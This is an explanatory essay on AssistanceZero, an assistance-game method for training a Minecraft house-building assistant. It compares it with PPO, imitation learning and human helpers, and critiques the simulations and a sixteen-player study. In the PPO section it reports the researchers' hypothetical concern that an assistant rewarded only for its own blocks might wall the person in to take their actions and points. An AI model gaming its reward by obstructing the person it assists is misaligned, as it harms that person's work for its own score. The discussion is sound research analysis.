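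MuZero assumes that each action has one definite result, which would bias its value estimates in the building game. In the example of the stone corner, the person extends the row 60 per cent of the time, which makes a stone block worth 0.8, and otherwise walks away, which makes it worth −0.2. A sensible assistant waits and then places stone only if the person extended the row. A model trained on this assistant's games, with only the assistant's actions as input, would predict that waiting and then placing stone earns 0.8. But an assistant that committed to this plan in advance would earn an average of only 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this bias. MuZero still did surprisingly well on the paper's tests with chance events, partly because its policy discouraged it from exploring the misleading branches. Adding branches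 for chance events removes the bias but widens the tree, so the search can't look as far ahead.

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which adds such branches. In the puzzle game 2048, for example, the player slides numbered tiles and then a new tile appears at random. In the search, the player's move leads to an "afterstate", and a chance outcome, drawn from predicted probabilities, then leads to the next position. Stochastic MuZero matched or exceeded the best earlier programs in 2048 and backgammon and was as good as MuZero at Go. According to *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022), Stochastic MuZero represents the chance outcomes with a fixed set of codes. AssistanceZero doesn't need such codes because the person's move takes the place of the chance outcome, and the program can observe that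 move directly.

*BetaZero* (Moss, Corso and colleagues, 2023) combined an AlphaZero-style network with a search over beliefs. It needs a complete model of the problem from the start. It represents the belief as a set of particles, updates them inside the tree, and gives the network their average and spread. In one test, a robot on a 20 × 20 grid had to find which of 20 rocks were worth collecting. BetaZero scored 13.09 on average, compared with 10.22 for POMCPOW, a descendant of POMCP, and 2.03 for BetaZero's policy head alone. In the Minecraft game, a set of particles would run into the shortage of candidate houses described earlier, and an average would poorly summarize houses that are either all stone or all wood. AssistanceZero's network has to form its own summary from the history.

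BetaZero also trains its policy head on a different target. AssistanceZero uses only each action's visit count, while BetaZero combines the count with the action's average result, because a short search may spend many of its visits on exploration.

### Eighteen recorded games

To find out how people build, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games in which five people built houses from the training set. In nine games, the person built alone, with instructions to work quickly and efficiently. In the other nine, the same experienced Minecraft player helped each time, without seeing the blueprint. Four of the five builders had played Minecraft before.

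The researchers used the recordings to train three human models by behaviour cloning: one on the solo games, one on the games with a helper, and one on all 18. They evaluated the models by cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the action the person took. Lower is better. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a cross-entropy of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.15.

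Eighteen games are very little data for a neural network, so the researchers used several methods to get more out of them. They randomly swapped the block types at each step, in both the world and the blueprint, so that a recording of someone adding stone to a stone wall could also serve as an example of adding glass to a glass wall. They also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them. For solo play, the combined model had a cross-entropy of 1.89. This rose to 2.41 without the swaps, 2.56 without dropout and 2.40 without the person's previous action as an input.

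Without LSTM memory, the figure was 2.13. A person's next action therefore depends on more than the present state and the goal, contrary to the formal definition of the assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that memory also lets one model represent people of different skill, because the model can adjust to how the player has built so far. AssistanceZero needs no changes to train with such a partner because its own predictions already depend on the history.

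The cloned models predict people well but build slowly. After ten minutes of solo building, the combined model had completed 41 per cent of the house on average, compared with 80 per cent for the people in the study. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. A small mistake puts the model in a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

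### How piKL adds planning

piKL, which Jacob and colleagues published in 2022, keeps the cloned model's habits but adds some foresight. It runs a tree search with the blueprint visible and uses AlphaZero's selection formula, with the cloned model in place of the policy head. The exploration weight $c$ determines how closely piKL follows the cloned model. Grill and colleagues had shown in 2020 that such a search approximately maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from the initial policy. Here that penalty keeps the simulated person close to the recorded behaviour.

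Suppose the search chooses between a useful action that always scores 1 and a useless one that always scores 0, but the cloned model gives the useful action a probability of only 0.3. With 100 simulations and $c=1$, the value AssistanceZero uses, the search tries the useful action about 94 times. With $c=10$ it does so about 55 times, and with $c=30$ about 38 times. A value of 30 therefore shifts the model only slightly towards better actions, but slight shifts at every step can add up over a whole house.

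Laidlaw and colleagues compared three values of $c$ for the model based on all 18 games. With $c=10$, it completed 82 per cent of the house in ten minutes, but its cross-entropy for solo play was 2.28. With $c=50$, it completed 65 per cent and its cross-entropy was 1.91. They chose $c=30$, which gave 75 per cent and 1.98. The close match with human building speed is therefore partly a result of tuning, so it doesn't independently confirm that piKL builds as people do.

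An ordinary search gives zero probability to any action it never tries, so the cross-entropy would be infinite if a real person took even one such action. The researchers therefore used a formula that approximates the policy the search would reach with unlimited simulations. The resulting policy gives every action a nonzero probability, and they also used it as the partner in training.

piKL also plans as though the other player will do nothing. This may explain a pattern in the results. Adding search to the three cloned models raised their cross-entropy by 0.07 to 0.12 for solo games, but by 0.21 to 0.23 for games with a helper. People seem to take some account of a helper in a way that piKL doesn't.

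### The eight models compared

The other two human models learned from reward alone, without any recordings. One used PPO with a bonus for randomness, which approximates a common theory that people usually choose good actions but sometimes slip. The other used AlphaZero. The researchers tested how well all eight models predicted people and how quickly they built 1,000 houses alone:

| Human model | Cross-entropy, solo games | Cross-entropy, games with helper | House built after 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
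|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Cloned, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| Cloned, games with helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Cloned, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, games with helper | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
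| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The PPO model predicts people's actions worse than a program that gives equal probability to all 12,100 moving, placing and breaking actions, including the impossible ones, which would score about 9.4. This is because the PPO model gives high probability to efficient actions that people often don't take. A reward-trained model also finishes nearly the whole house in five minutes, which leaves an assistant little to do.

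The researchers used cross-validation for the cloned and piKL models. The instructions on PyPI describe training with one participant left out and then testing on that person, so the scores reflect how well habits learned from four people carry over to a fifth. The gap is large enough to establish that recorded play predicts people far better than the assumption of near-perfect building does. Five people are too few to tell whether a difference as small as 1.89 versus 1.98 would hold for players in general. Only one of them was new to Minecraft, so the recordings can't separate what beginners do from what that one person did.

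More recordings would probably have helped. The model trained on all 18 games predicted both solo play and play with a helper better than the models trained only on the nine games of each kind.

The recordings also cover a narrow range of situations. Everyone had a fixed blueprint, so nobody changed their mind about the house. The only helper was a skilled person, so the games don't show how people react to an AI assistant's mistakes, such as building a wall too high. piKL can still break a misplaced block because its search takes into account the reward for doing so. But this reaction is partly based on an assumption about what a sensible builder would do, and real people might ignore the mistake, work round it or stop to watch.

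### Every assistant with every partner

To test how assistants do with unfamiliar partners, Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of the eight human models and had each assistant play 100 games with every model. The table gives the average number of place and break actions that the simulated person took with four of the partners, and the median over all eight:

| Assistant's training partner | Median, all partners | Cloned, all games | piKL, all games | PPO | AlphaZero |
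|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 241 | 200 | 250 | 389 | 519 |
| PPO | 227 | 191 | 230 | 401 | 368 |
| AlphaZero | 212 | 192 | 215 | 434 | 346 |
| Cloned, solo games | 204 | 164 | 208 | 537 | 462 |
| Cloned, games with helper | 190 | 163 | 204 | 507 | 358 |
| Cloned, all games | 201 | 166 | 204 | 529 | 357 |
| piKL, solo games | 181 | 171 | 192 | 444 | 319 |
| piKL, games with helper | 176 | 166 | 187 | 429 | 316 |
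| piKL, all games | 182 | 159 | 183 | 450 | 352 |

Assistants trained with piKL reduced the median by about a quarter, compared with 6 per cent for PPO and 12 per cent for AlphaZero. The median share of the house completed hardly changed, at 84 to 89 per cent with an assistant and 87 per cent without. Assistants trained with reward-based partners had learned to interpret the moves of near-perfect builders, which was less useful with partners who build more like people.

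The median makes piKL look better than it does across the whole table. PPO and AlphaZero partners always take the most actions and cloned partners always take the fewest, so the median falls among the three piKL partners. With the cloned partners, the assistants trained with piKL had no clear advantage over those trained with cloned models. The case for piKL therefore depends on whether its partners behave more like real people than the cloned ones do. The piKL partners' building speed supports this, but their cross-entropy, which is slightly higher than that of the cloned partners, does not support it.

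Every assistant made the PPO partner take between 12 and 148 more actions, probably because the partner had to undo the assistant's mistakes. The pair still completed 98 or 99 per cent of the house. The partner would have finished almost everything quickly on its own, so the assistant had little chance to make up for its mistakes. An assistant that helps a slower builder can therefore make more work for a very fast one.

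Laidlaw and colleagues chose the assistant trained with the piKL model based on all 18 games for the rest of their experiments. That piKL model predicted people better than the other two. The assistant trained with the piKL model based on games with a helper had a slightly lower median, 176 against 182, but the difference is probably noise. The group's averages over 1,000 games have margins of about three or four actions, which suggests margins of ten or more for 100 games.

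## Simulation experiments: tree search compared with other training methods

In their simulation experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues had each assistant play many games with a simulated person and averaged three measures:

- Goal completed is the percentage of the house that is finished when the game ends, whoever built it.
- Human actions is the number of place and break actions that the simulated person took. Walking doesn't count.
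- Assistant's share is the percentage of the house that the assistant built. Some of the published values are negative, so the measure evidently subtracts the assistant's mistakes.

A helpful assistant reduces the number of human actions without reducing the percentage completed. The number of actions alone is a poor measure of helpfulness, because a person who builds nothing takes no actions.

### Results with a cloned builder

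To compare training algorithms, the researchers used a behaviour-cloned human model as the partner in both training and testing. Each assistant then played 1,000 games with this partner on houses from the test set.

| Assistant | Goal completed | Human actions | Assistant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
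| PPO without memory, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with an extra block-placing loss | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The margins of error are about one percentage point for goal completion, three actions for the number of human actions, and between 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points for the assistant's share. AssistanceZero's lead over the best PPO assistant is much larger than these margins on every measure.

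If the two players' shares add up to the total, the simulated person built about 53 per cent of the house when AssistanceZero helped, compared with 71 per cent when working alone. So of the 27 per cent that the assistant built, about 18 points replaced work the person would have done, and the other nine were parts of the house that this slow builder would have left unfinished.

The assistants were tested with the same human model they were trained with, so the experiment measures how well each algorithm finds a best response to that fixed model. It doesn't show how the assistants would do with other partners.

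### Why PPO learned to do almost nothing

PPO can build nearly any house in this world if it can see the blueprint, so its trouble as an assistant must come from the hidden goal or the second player. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this trouble to noise in the reward, which arises because the assistant is also rewarded for the person's blocks and because even sensible guesses about the house are sometimes wrong.

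A rough calculation shows how much noise this can add. Suppose the assistant places a block that has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Each attempt earns either +1 or −1, with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.92. PPO also counts the discounted reward from later steps. If the person places a correct block on one step in eight, at random, their blocks add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.06. To estimate the value of the assistant's block with a standard error of 0.2, PPO would need about 21 attempts if only that block counted, and about 49 if the person's blocks counted too. The assistant's later actions add more noise, and the same situation rarely comes up twice.

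The noise matters most at the start, when the assistant acts nearly at random. Even in a cell that should be solid, a random choice among the nine solid block types is right only one time in nine. Waiting loses no points, so early training mostly teaches the assistant that placing and breaking blocks does. PPO makes these actions less likely before it has learned when they would gain points, and an assistant that rarely places a block gets little evidence about which blocks are good. In some runs the assistant only waited and walked about, and in others it repeatedly placed and broke the same block, gaining and losing the same number of points each time.

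AssistanceZero avoids part of this problem. Its goal head has the true house as a label at every training step, so it learns from the person's actions even while the assistant does nothing.

The researchers tried 21 versions of PPO, and the assistant built more than 1 per cent of the house in only two of them. In the worst, the assistant's share was −14.4 per cent and the completed part of the house fell to 62.4 per cent, well below what the person managed alone. The best version used two of the changes they tested. The assistant received reward only for its own actions, and an extra loss, phased out over the first two million steps, favoured the correct block type whenever the assistant placed a block in a cell that should be solid.

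Rewarding only the assistant's own actions reduces the noise, but it also changes the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might prevent the person from acting so that it can take the same actions itself. The assistant gains nothing under the shared reward by keeping the person away from missing blocks, but under the modified reward it loses the chance to earn a point each time the person places one. It could wall the person in, lose a point for each misplaced block, and get most of those points back by breaking the wall later. The researchers don't report that any assistant did this, but the best PPO score comes from training with the modified reward, which no longer solves the assistance game.

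Another attempted remedy was a goal-prediction loss like AssistanceZero's, which trained PPO's network to predict the finished house. In five pairs of PPO versions that differed only in this loss, adding it raised the assistant's share by at most 0.6 points in two pairs and lowered it by 1.1 to 4.4 points in the other three. A lack of labels therefore does not fully explain PPO's difficulty. However, the policy never received the predicted house as an input and only shared the network's earlier layers with the goal prediction. PPO still had to learn from noisy reward how to use whatever those layers had learned about the goal.

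The comparison with PPO has some weaknesses. PPO trained for 300 iterations, or about 4.9 million steps, while AssistanceZero trained for 8.2 million steps and ran 100 simulations at each step. PPO might have done better with longer training, although an assistant that has almost stopped placing blocks would first have to start placing them again. The margins of error also include only random variation between test games, not differences between training runs. One version of PPO, without memory and with reward only for its own actions, has a share of 3.5 per cent in the main results and 0.0 per cent in the appendix, so differences of a few points between PPO versions mean little. AssistanceZero's lead of about 20 points is much too large to dismiss for this reason, and picking the best of 21 versions gave PPO a small advantage, if anything.

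### Two assistants trained by imitation

Laidlaw and colleagues next tested whether an assistant could learn to help by copying people, as many commercial assistants do. They built one assistant to resemble GitHub Copilot, a programming tool that suggests how to continue a piece of code. They took the human model cloned from all 18 recorded games and had it build houses in 10,000 new games. They then deleted the blueprint from the data and trained a network to predict the builder's next action without it. The resulting "pretrained" assistant does whatever it expects the builder to do next.

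The assistant acts mainly when it is confident, because the researchers sampled its actions at a temperature of 0.3. This means raising each probability to the power 1/0.3 and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives waiting a probability of 0.30 and each of 14 possible placements 0.05. The adjustment lowers the placements' combined probability from 0.70 to about 0.03, so the assistant almost always waits. If the network instead gave one placement 0.70 and waiting 0.30, the adjustment would raise the placement's probability to about 0.94.

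The other imitator corresponds to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage of chatbot training in which a model learns to copy answers written by people. The researchers trained the pretrained network further on examples of helping, all of them actions taken by one experienced player in nine of the recorded games. They tried 540 combinations of settings for 100 games each, tested the best 20 for 1,000 games each, and kept the one whose assistant built the largest share of the house.

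All three assistants played with the piKL human model based on all 18 games, which builds at about the speed of a real person:

| Assistant | Goal completed | Human actions | Assistant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% ± 0.8 | 245 ± 4 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% ± 0.7 | 240 ± 4 | 2.3% ± 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned (SFT) | 90.4% ± 0.7 | 241 ± 4 | 2.9% ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% ± 2.4 | 179 ± 11 | 26.0% ± 3.3 |

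AssistanceZero saved the simulated person 66 actions, or 27 per cent. The assistants trained by imitation saved four or five, which is close enough to the margins of error that they may have saved none. The paper reports 1,000 games for every assistant, but AssistanceZero's margins for the share of the building completed and the number of human actions are about three times as wide as the other assistants', which would fit a test of roughly 100 games. The saving in actions is still far too large to be due to chance, but the rise in the share completed, from 90.0 to 92.6 per cent, could be chance.

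The kind of help also depended on the partner. Working alone, the cloned builder left nearly 30 per cent of the house unfinished, so an assistant could help complete much more of it. The piKL partner left only 10 per cent unfinished, and nearly all of AssistanceZero's work was work that this partner would otherwise have done.

AssistanceZero had an advantage in this test because it had trained with the same piKL partner for millions of steps, while the imitators had never played with it. The tests that paired every assistant with every partner suggest that this familiarity explains only part of the lead. An AssistanceZero assistant trained with the cloned model based on all 18 games reduced the same piKL partner's actions from 250 to 204 over 100 games. That reduction is smaller than after training with piKL, but about ten times the reduction from the imitators.

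All three assistants depended on the same 18 recordings. The imitators copied the recorded behaviour directly or through a cloned model, while AssistanceZero practised with a simulated person based on the recordings. The large difference in results is good evidence that, with so few recordings, practising with a simulated person produces a better assistant than copying does. It doesn't establish how the methods would compare given thousands of games with skilled helpers. Unlike the imitators, AssistanceZero also needed a reward function that could check every block against the finished house.

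### The missing comparison with RLHF

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but they didn't train an assistant with RLHF. They give two reasons. First, RLHF usually treats the assistant as the only agent, so it would have to be adapted to account for the second player in the building game. Second, raters of chatbots usually compare alternative replies to the same conversation. The equivalent in Minecraft would be to compare single actions, but more than half of these are movements, and a rater could hardly tell whether stepping left was more helpful than flying up.

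The AssistanceZero paper also says that fine-tuning alone often brings language models close to the results of RLHF. This is weak support for using the fine-tuned assistant as a substitute for one trained with RLHF, because a language model starts with broad abilities learned from an enormous amount of text, and a modest number of good examples can bring them out. The Minecraft network started with simulated games by a clumsy builder, and after fine-tuning it still built only 3 per cent of the house. Feedback on longer stretches of play might have improved it considerably, or not at all. The simulations therefore support a claim about how assistance games compare with imitation, but they did not test RLHF.

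### Removing the memory and the overfitting penalty

In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a system and measure how much worse the system does. Laidlaw and colleagues did this for two parts of AssistanceZero's training:

| Version of AssistanceZero | Goal completed | Human actions | Assistant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.5% ± 3.2 | 154 ± 9 | 25.2% ± 4.6 |
| No LSTM memory | 69.0% ± 3.6 | 192 ± 11 | −0.6% ± 5.2 |
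| No overfitting penalty | 76.8% ± 2.6 | 167 ± 10 | 18.1% ± 5.1 |

The assistant was useless without its memory, even though the network can see which player last changed each cell, so the current grid contains much of the history. The grid doesn't record the order in which the person worked, or what stood in a cell before the person broke it. The simulated person also has a memory, so its next move is harder to predict from the current state alone.

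PPO, by contrast, did slightly better without memory. This may be because the reward was too noisy for PPO to learn what to remember, whereas AssistanceZero's memory can learn from two sets of labels at every step, the finished house and the person's next action.

Tree search helps little here if the predictions it relies on are poor. The version without memory still had the search, the goal head and all the other parts of the training method, but it did no better than the PPO assistants.

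The evidence is weaker for the overfitting penalty, which keeps the goal head close to its earlier predictions. Removing it lowered the assistant's share by 7.1 points, just outside the margin of error of about 6.9 points if the two scores vary independently. Removing it also increased human actions by 13, just inside the margin for that difference. The penalty probably helps, but another training run could easily give a much larger or smaller difference.

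### What the search contributes

In the most informative ablation, AssistanceZero took its actions directly from the policy head during the test, without search. It built 27.3 per cent of the house, compared with 27.0 per cent with search, and the simulated person took 158 actions in both cases. AssistanceZero's lead over PPO therefore can't come from extra computation while it is helping.

During training, the policy head learned entirely by imitating searches of 100 simulations. A search during the test starts from the policy head's probabilities and uses only 20 simulations, so it may add little.

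According to the instructions on PyPI, more simulations may improve performance, but the published evaluations with search always used 20 simulations. The test without search used only the partner from training. With an unfamiliar person, search could help by correcting a poor first choice, or do harm by planning from wrong predictions of what the person will do.

Other researchers had found a similar pattern in MuZero. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated three uses of its search: producing targets for the policy head, choosing actions during training, and choosing actions in the final test. They tried the combinations on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and a small version of Go. On their scale, an untrained policy scores 0 and the full program scores 100:

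| How MuZero used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Not at all (targets from one step of lookahead) | 46.7 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| To produce targets | 68.5 |
| For both of these | 90.3 |
| For both, and in the final test | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. Search in the final test made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the program has to swing up a jointed pendulum. Deep search was often unnecessary, and training with a search only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Go.

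AssistanceZero's results fit this pattern, but the parallel is incomplete. Hamrick and colleagues note that their tasks were mostly deterministic and gave the program nearly all the information it needed, while AssistanceZero has to deal with a hidden goal and an unpredictable partner. They also measured how much search contributed by training versions with little or no search. No such version of AssistanceZero exists, so the published results show that a policy trained with search no longer needs it, but not that search was necessary to learn the policy.

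### Whether looking ahead explains the gain

Tree search gives AssistanceZero two benefits that the experiments don't separate. It looks several steps ahead, so it can account for what the person may reveal and what the assistant could do afterwards. It also replaces the real reward with an expected one, which doesn't require looking ahead. A stone block with a 70 per cent chance of being right scores 0.4 every time, instead of sometimes +1 and sometimes −1. This removes much of the noise that made PPO fail.

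An assistant without foresight could test which benefit matters. It would use AssistanceZero's goal head and, at each step, take the action with the highest immediate expected reward,

$$\arg\max_{a^R}\;\sum_{\theta}R^R(s,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p^\phi(\theta\mid h),$$

where $R^R$ is the part of the reward that comes from the assistant's own action. In practice, it would place or break whichever block within reach was most likely to be a correct change, provided the odds were better than even. Walking earns nothing by itself, so the assistant would also need a simple rule for moving towards the next promising block. Laidlaw and colleagues report no baseline of this kind.

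*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two related shortcuts in a smaller assistance game, a puzzle with doors, keys and gems. One is the QMDP rule that CAPIR used, which picks the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals that remain possible. The other samples one goal from the belief and follows the best plan for it. The QMDP rule was safer when the quickest route to the most likely goal would have put another goal out of reach. In a problem where the belief was wrong, the QMDP rule failed, while sampling sometimes helped by chance. Averaging over goals is more natural in the building game, because sampling a house cell by cell from the goal head would produce a jumble of mismatched blocks.

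Two theoretical results suggest that a greedy assistant might do well. Fern and colleagues proved that a simple rule comes close to the best possible result when bad suggestions do no harm. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that treating the goal as known after one step is optimal in some games. The building game meets neither set of conditions, but either player can break a misplaced block, so a wrong guess is easy to undo. In the earlier stone corner example, placing the likely block at once, as the greedy rule would, was slightly better than waiting for more evidence.

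Foresight could still help the assistant decide where to walk, since a good position may put a dozen useful blocks within reach a few steps later. The assistant may also do better to leave a block to the person who is about to place it, and work on a different one. A greedy rule would rank the two blocks equally if both were equally likely to be correct.

If a greedy assistant also built about a quarter of the house, AssistanceZero's goal predictions would explain most of its results. If it built only a few per cent, the case for planning would be much stronger. The group has released a trained AssistanceZero network, so a first version of this test would not require training a new one.

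## The experiment with sixteen human players

All the tests so far used simulated partners, and a real player might build in ways that no human model does. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues first presented the algorithm in a 2024 workshop paper, *Scalably Solving Assistance Games*, whose abstract reported only that it helped simulated humans. For the 2025 paper, the group asked sixteen people to play with the assistants in Minecraft itself.

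### Five builds of the same house

Each participant received a different house, drawn at random from the test set. Laidlaw and colleagues confirm that none of the assistants, including the human one, had seen the houses before. Participants answered questions about their experience with games, read a guide to the controls, and built their house once alone for practice. They then built the same house four more times:

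- alone
- with the imitator, the fine-tuned assistant that had learned to help by copying a person
- with AssistanceZero, trained with the piKL model based on all 18 recorded games
- with an experienced Minecraft player as the helper

Players could display the whole blueprint, only the blocks they could place next, or no blueprint. A modified version of Minecraft detected their actions and passed them to the assistant's program, which sent back the assistant's actions. AssistanceZero ran 20 simulations per move to keep pace with the game.

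The researchers told the players that the assistant couldn't see the blueprint, but not which assistant they had or whether the three assistants differed. Players may still have guessed which one they had, since the imitator did very little and a person moves differently from a program. They filled in a questionnaire after each build. The players were between 18 and 39, and each received a $20 gift card.

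Comparing each player only with themselves, on the same house, removes a lot of variation. A beginner building a large house takes many more actions than an expert building a small one, and if the sixteen players had been split into four separate groups, such differences could easily have hidden the assistant's effect.

### Ratings and actions

Players rated each assistant's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5. The margins are 90 per cent confidence intervals:

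| Assistant | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Imitator | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

Laidlaw and colleagues call AssistanceZero "nearly as helpful" as the expert in the caption of their summary chart, but refer to a "sizeable gap" in the main text. The ratings fit the main text better. AssistanceZero's rating is 1.4 points above the imitator's and 0.9 below the expert's, which puts it about 60 per cent of the way from the imitator to the expert. If the three ratings varied independently, the margins on these differences would be about 0.5 and 0.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either. A player-by-player comparison would be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one.

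The imitator is a weak baseline because it built only 3 per cent of the house in simulation, and players said it was no help at all. Its rating of 1.7 is therefore roughly what people give an assistant that does almost nothing. Building alone and building with the expert are more informative comparisons.

The researchers divided the number of place and break actions each player needed to finish the house with an assistant by the number the same player needed alone. With AssistanceZero, players took significantly fewer actions (one-sided t-test, p < 0.05). The paper shows the size of the reduction only in a box plot, with an axis marked from −40 to +20 per cent, and does not state the average or median as a number. The result therefore can't be compared exactly with that of the simulated partner, which took 27 per cent fewer actions.

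A fairly small effect is enough to pass the test. With sixteen players, a one-sided t-test on the ratios passes the 5 per cent threshold if the average reduction is at least 0.44 standard deviations. If the change in actions varied between players with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average saving of about 9 per cent would be enough. A two-sided test, which also covers the possibility that the assistant makes more work, would need about 11 per cent. It would have been the more cautious choice, because in simulation every assistant made the very fast PPO partner take more actions. The paper reports only "p < 0.05", so readers can't tell whether the result would have passed a two-sided test.

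Laidlaw and colleagues do not report a significance test comparing the assistants on the number of actions, so the evidence that AssistanceZero helps real people more than the imitator does comes mainly from the ratings. The comparison with building alone provides the evidence that it saves them work.

On the questionnaire, Laidlaw and colleagues also asked players to rate their own performance and to say how much they agreed with eight statements. Two were about whether the assistant should have placed and broken more or fewer blocks. Others were about whether it understood the player's intentions, predicted the house well, learned from its mistakes, or behaved predictably. The researchers chart the average answers with 90 per cent intervals, and in the text they single out only the written comments, in which players praised AssistanceZero for learning from corrections.

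One of the statements was "I preferred building the house with the assistant instead of by myself." This was the study's closest measure of whether people would choose to use the assistant. The helpfulness rating doesn't measure this, since someone might find an assistant moderately helpful and still prefer to work alone.

### Practice and the order of the builds

People get better at building the same house with practice. Suppose a player without help would need 300 actions on the first measured build, then 285, 275 and 270. If everyone built alone first and with AssistanceZero last, AssistanceZero would appear to save 10 per cent of the actions even if it gave no help.

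The practice build should absorb some of this learning, including most of the time spent getting used to the controls. For the rest, the researchers used a Latin square, a set of orders in which each condition appears once in each position. They drew four random orders of the conditions and derived sixteen from them, one per player. The likeliest method is rotation, which would turn one order into four like this:

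| First build | Second build | Third build | Fourth build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Imitator | AssistanceZero | Expert |
| Imitator | AssistanceZero | Expert | Alone |
| AssistanceZero | Expert | Alone | Imitator |
| Expert | Alone | Imitator | AssistanceZero |

Each condition then comes in each position for four of the sixteen players. In the example, a useless assistant and building alone would both average 282.5 actions, so the effect of practice would no longer be mistaken for help from the assistant. Dividing by each player's own count leaves a tiny bias against the assistant. A useless assistant would score 0.90 with a player who built alone first and used it last, and 1.11 with a player who did the reverse, for an average slightly above 1.

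Balancing the positions doesn't necessarily balance what comes just before each build. In the table, AssistanceZero follows the imitator in three of the four orders and never follows the expert. This could raise its rating, because almost any help looks good after an assistant that did nothing. It could also affect the number of actions, if players learned a faster way of building from the expert and used it in the next round. The other three sets of orders may have evened this out, but four random draws don't guarantee it, and the paper doesn't list the orders.

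A later study of game companions, *What Can I Do for You* (2026), avoided this problem. In it, 24 people each played a virtual reality game in four modes, following one of four orders. Across those orders, every mode came immediately after every other mode exactly once, so no mode benefited more than another from what came before it.

### One expert and sixteen players

Only one person served as the expert helper. The appendix describes this person as an experienced player from the same institution who was not a co-author, and the acknowledgements name Micah Carroll. The margin of 0.5 points reflects variation among the sixteen players who gave ratings, but not variation among possible helpers. Another expert might have scored 3.5 or 4.5, so the study can't establish how far AssistanceZero is from skilled human help in general.

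Some features of the comparison favoured the expert. The expert could improve from one session to the next, while the program's network stayed the same. The expert also knew what the experiment was about, and may have tried harder than an ordinary helper would. Others favoured the program. It received an exact record of every block in the world, including those behind walls, while the expert had to look around through an ordinary game screen and couldn't ask the player anything.

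Sixteen players are enough to detect a difference as large as the one between AssistanceZero and the imitator, but too few to show reliably whether beginners benefit more than experienced players or whether the assistant gets in the way of very fast builders, as it did in simulation. The study also tested only one version of AssistanceZero, the one trained with piKL. The results support the claim that this version can help real people, but they don't show that training with a cloned model would have worked less well.

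### How the task differed from ordinary use

The fixed blueprint made the assistant's task easier. Every player had a complete plan and kept to it, so each block they placed remained good evidence about the house until the end. Someone designing their own house might decide halfway through to add a second floor, and the assistant would have to detect that its earlier evidence was out of date, though its training never included such a change. The houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's starting belief about what the player was building suited them.

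The ban on speech made the assistant's task harder than it would be in many real settings, where a user could say "stone walls, three blocks high". In one mode of the virtual reality study, players said "Hey agent" and then gave the companion spoken commands. AssistanceZero cannot use such commands, so allowing speech would have helped only the expert. The ban probably narrowed the gap between the expert and AssistanceZero.

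Players also had only one build to get used to each assistant. With more practice, they might have learned which blocks to place first to make their plan clear, or when to leave a wall for the assistant to finish. The lack of practice probably hurt AssistanceZero's results, unless such deliberate signals would have led it to predict the wrong plan.

The practice build could have made an assistant either more or less useful. A player who already knows the house makes fewer mistakes, so their actions are easier to interpret. But they also build faster, which leaves less for an assistant to do.

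### What a count of actions leaves out

Counting place and break actions captures an important part of the extra work a bad assistant causes. If the assistant misplaces a block and the player removes it, that removal counts against the assistant. The count leaves out walking, waiting and total build time, and the published results include no completion times.

It also leaves out attention. A player with an active assistant has to notice what it has built, check it against the blueprint, and decide what to do next as the house keeps changing. A player could place 50 fewer blocks and still find the work more tiring. Leaving out attention probably favours AssistanceZero over building alone, where there is no assistant to monitor. Leaving out walking may work against AssistanceZero, if the assistant saves the player trips to the far side of the house.

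A standard way to measure this kind of effort is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. In the game experiments of *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants filled it in after solving a puzzle with or without an AI assistant. They rated the assistant on a separate form in a new browser tab, because people can treat computers as they treat other people, which may affect their ratings. In the Minecraft study, any general politeness would have raised the ratings of all three assistants, so it matters less for comparing them than for judging whether 3.1 is a good score.

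### Repeating the experiment

No other group appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with new players. The closest work is BlockAssist, an open-source Minecraft program that follows the AssistanceZero setup and learns from its users' actions. Gensyn, the company behind it, presents it in *Introducing BlockAssist* as an early demo, which is not a controlled comparison with people building alone.

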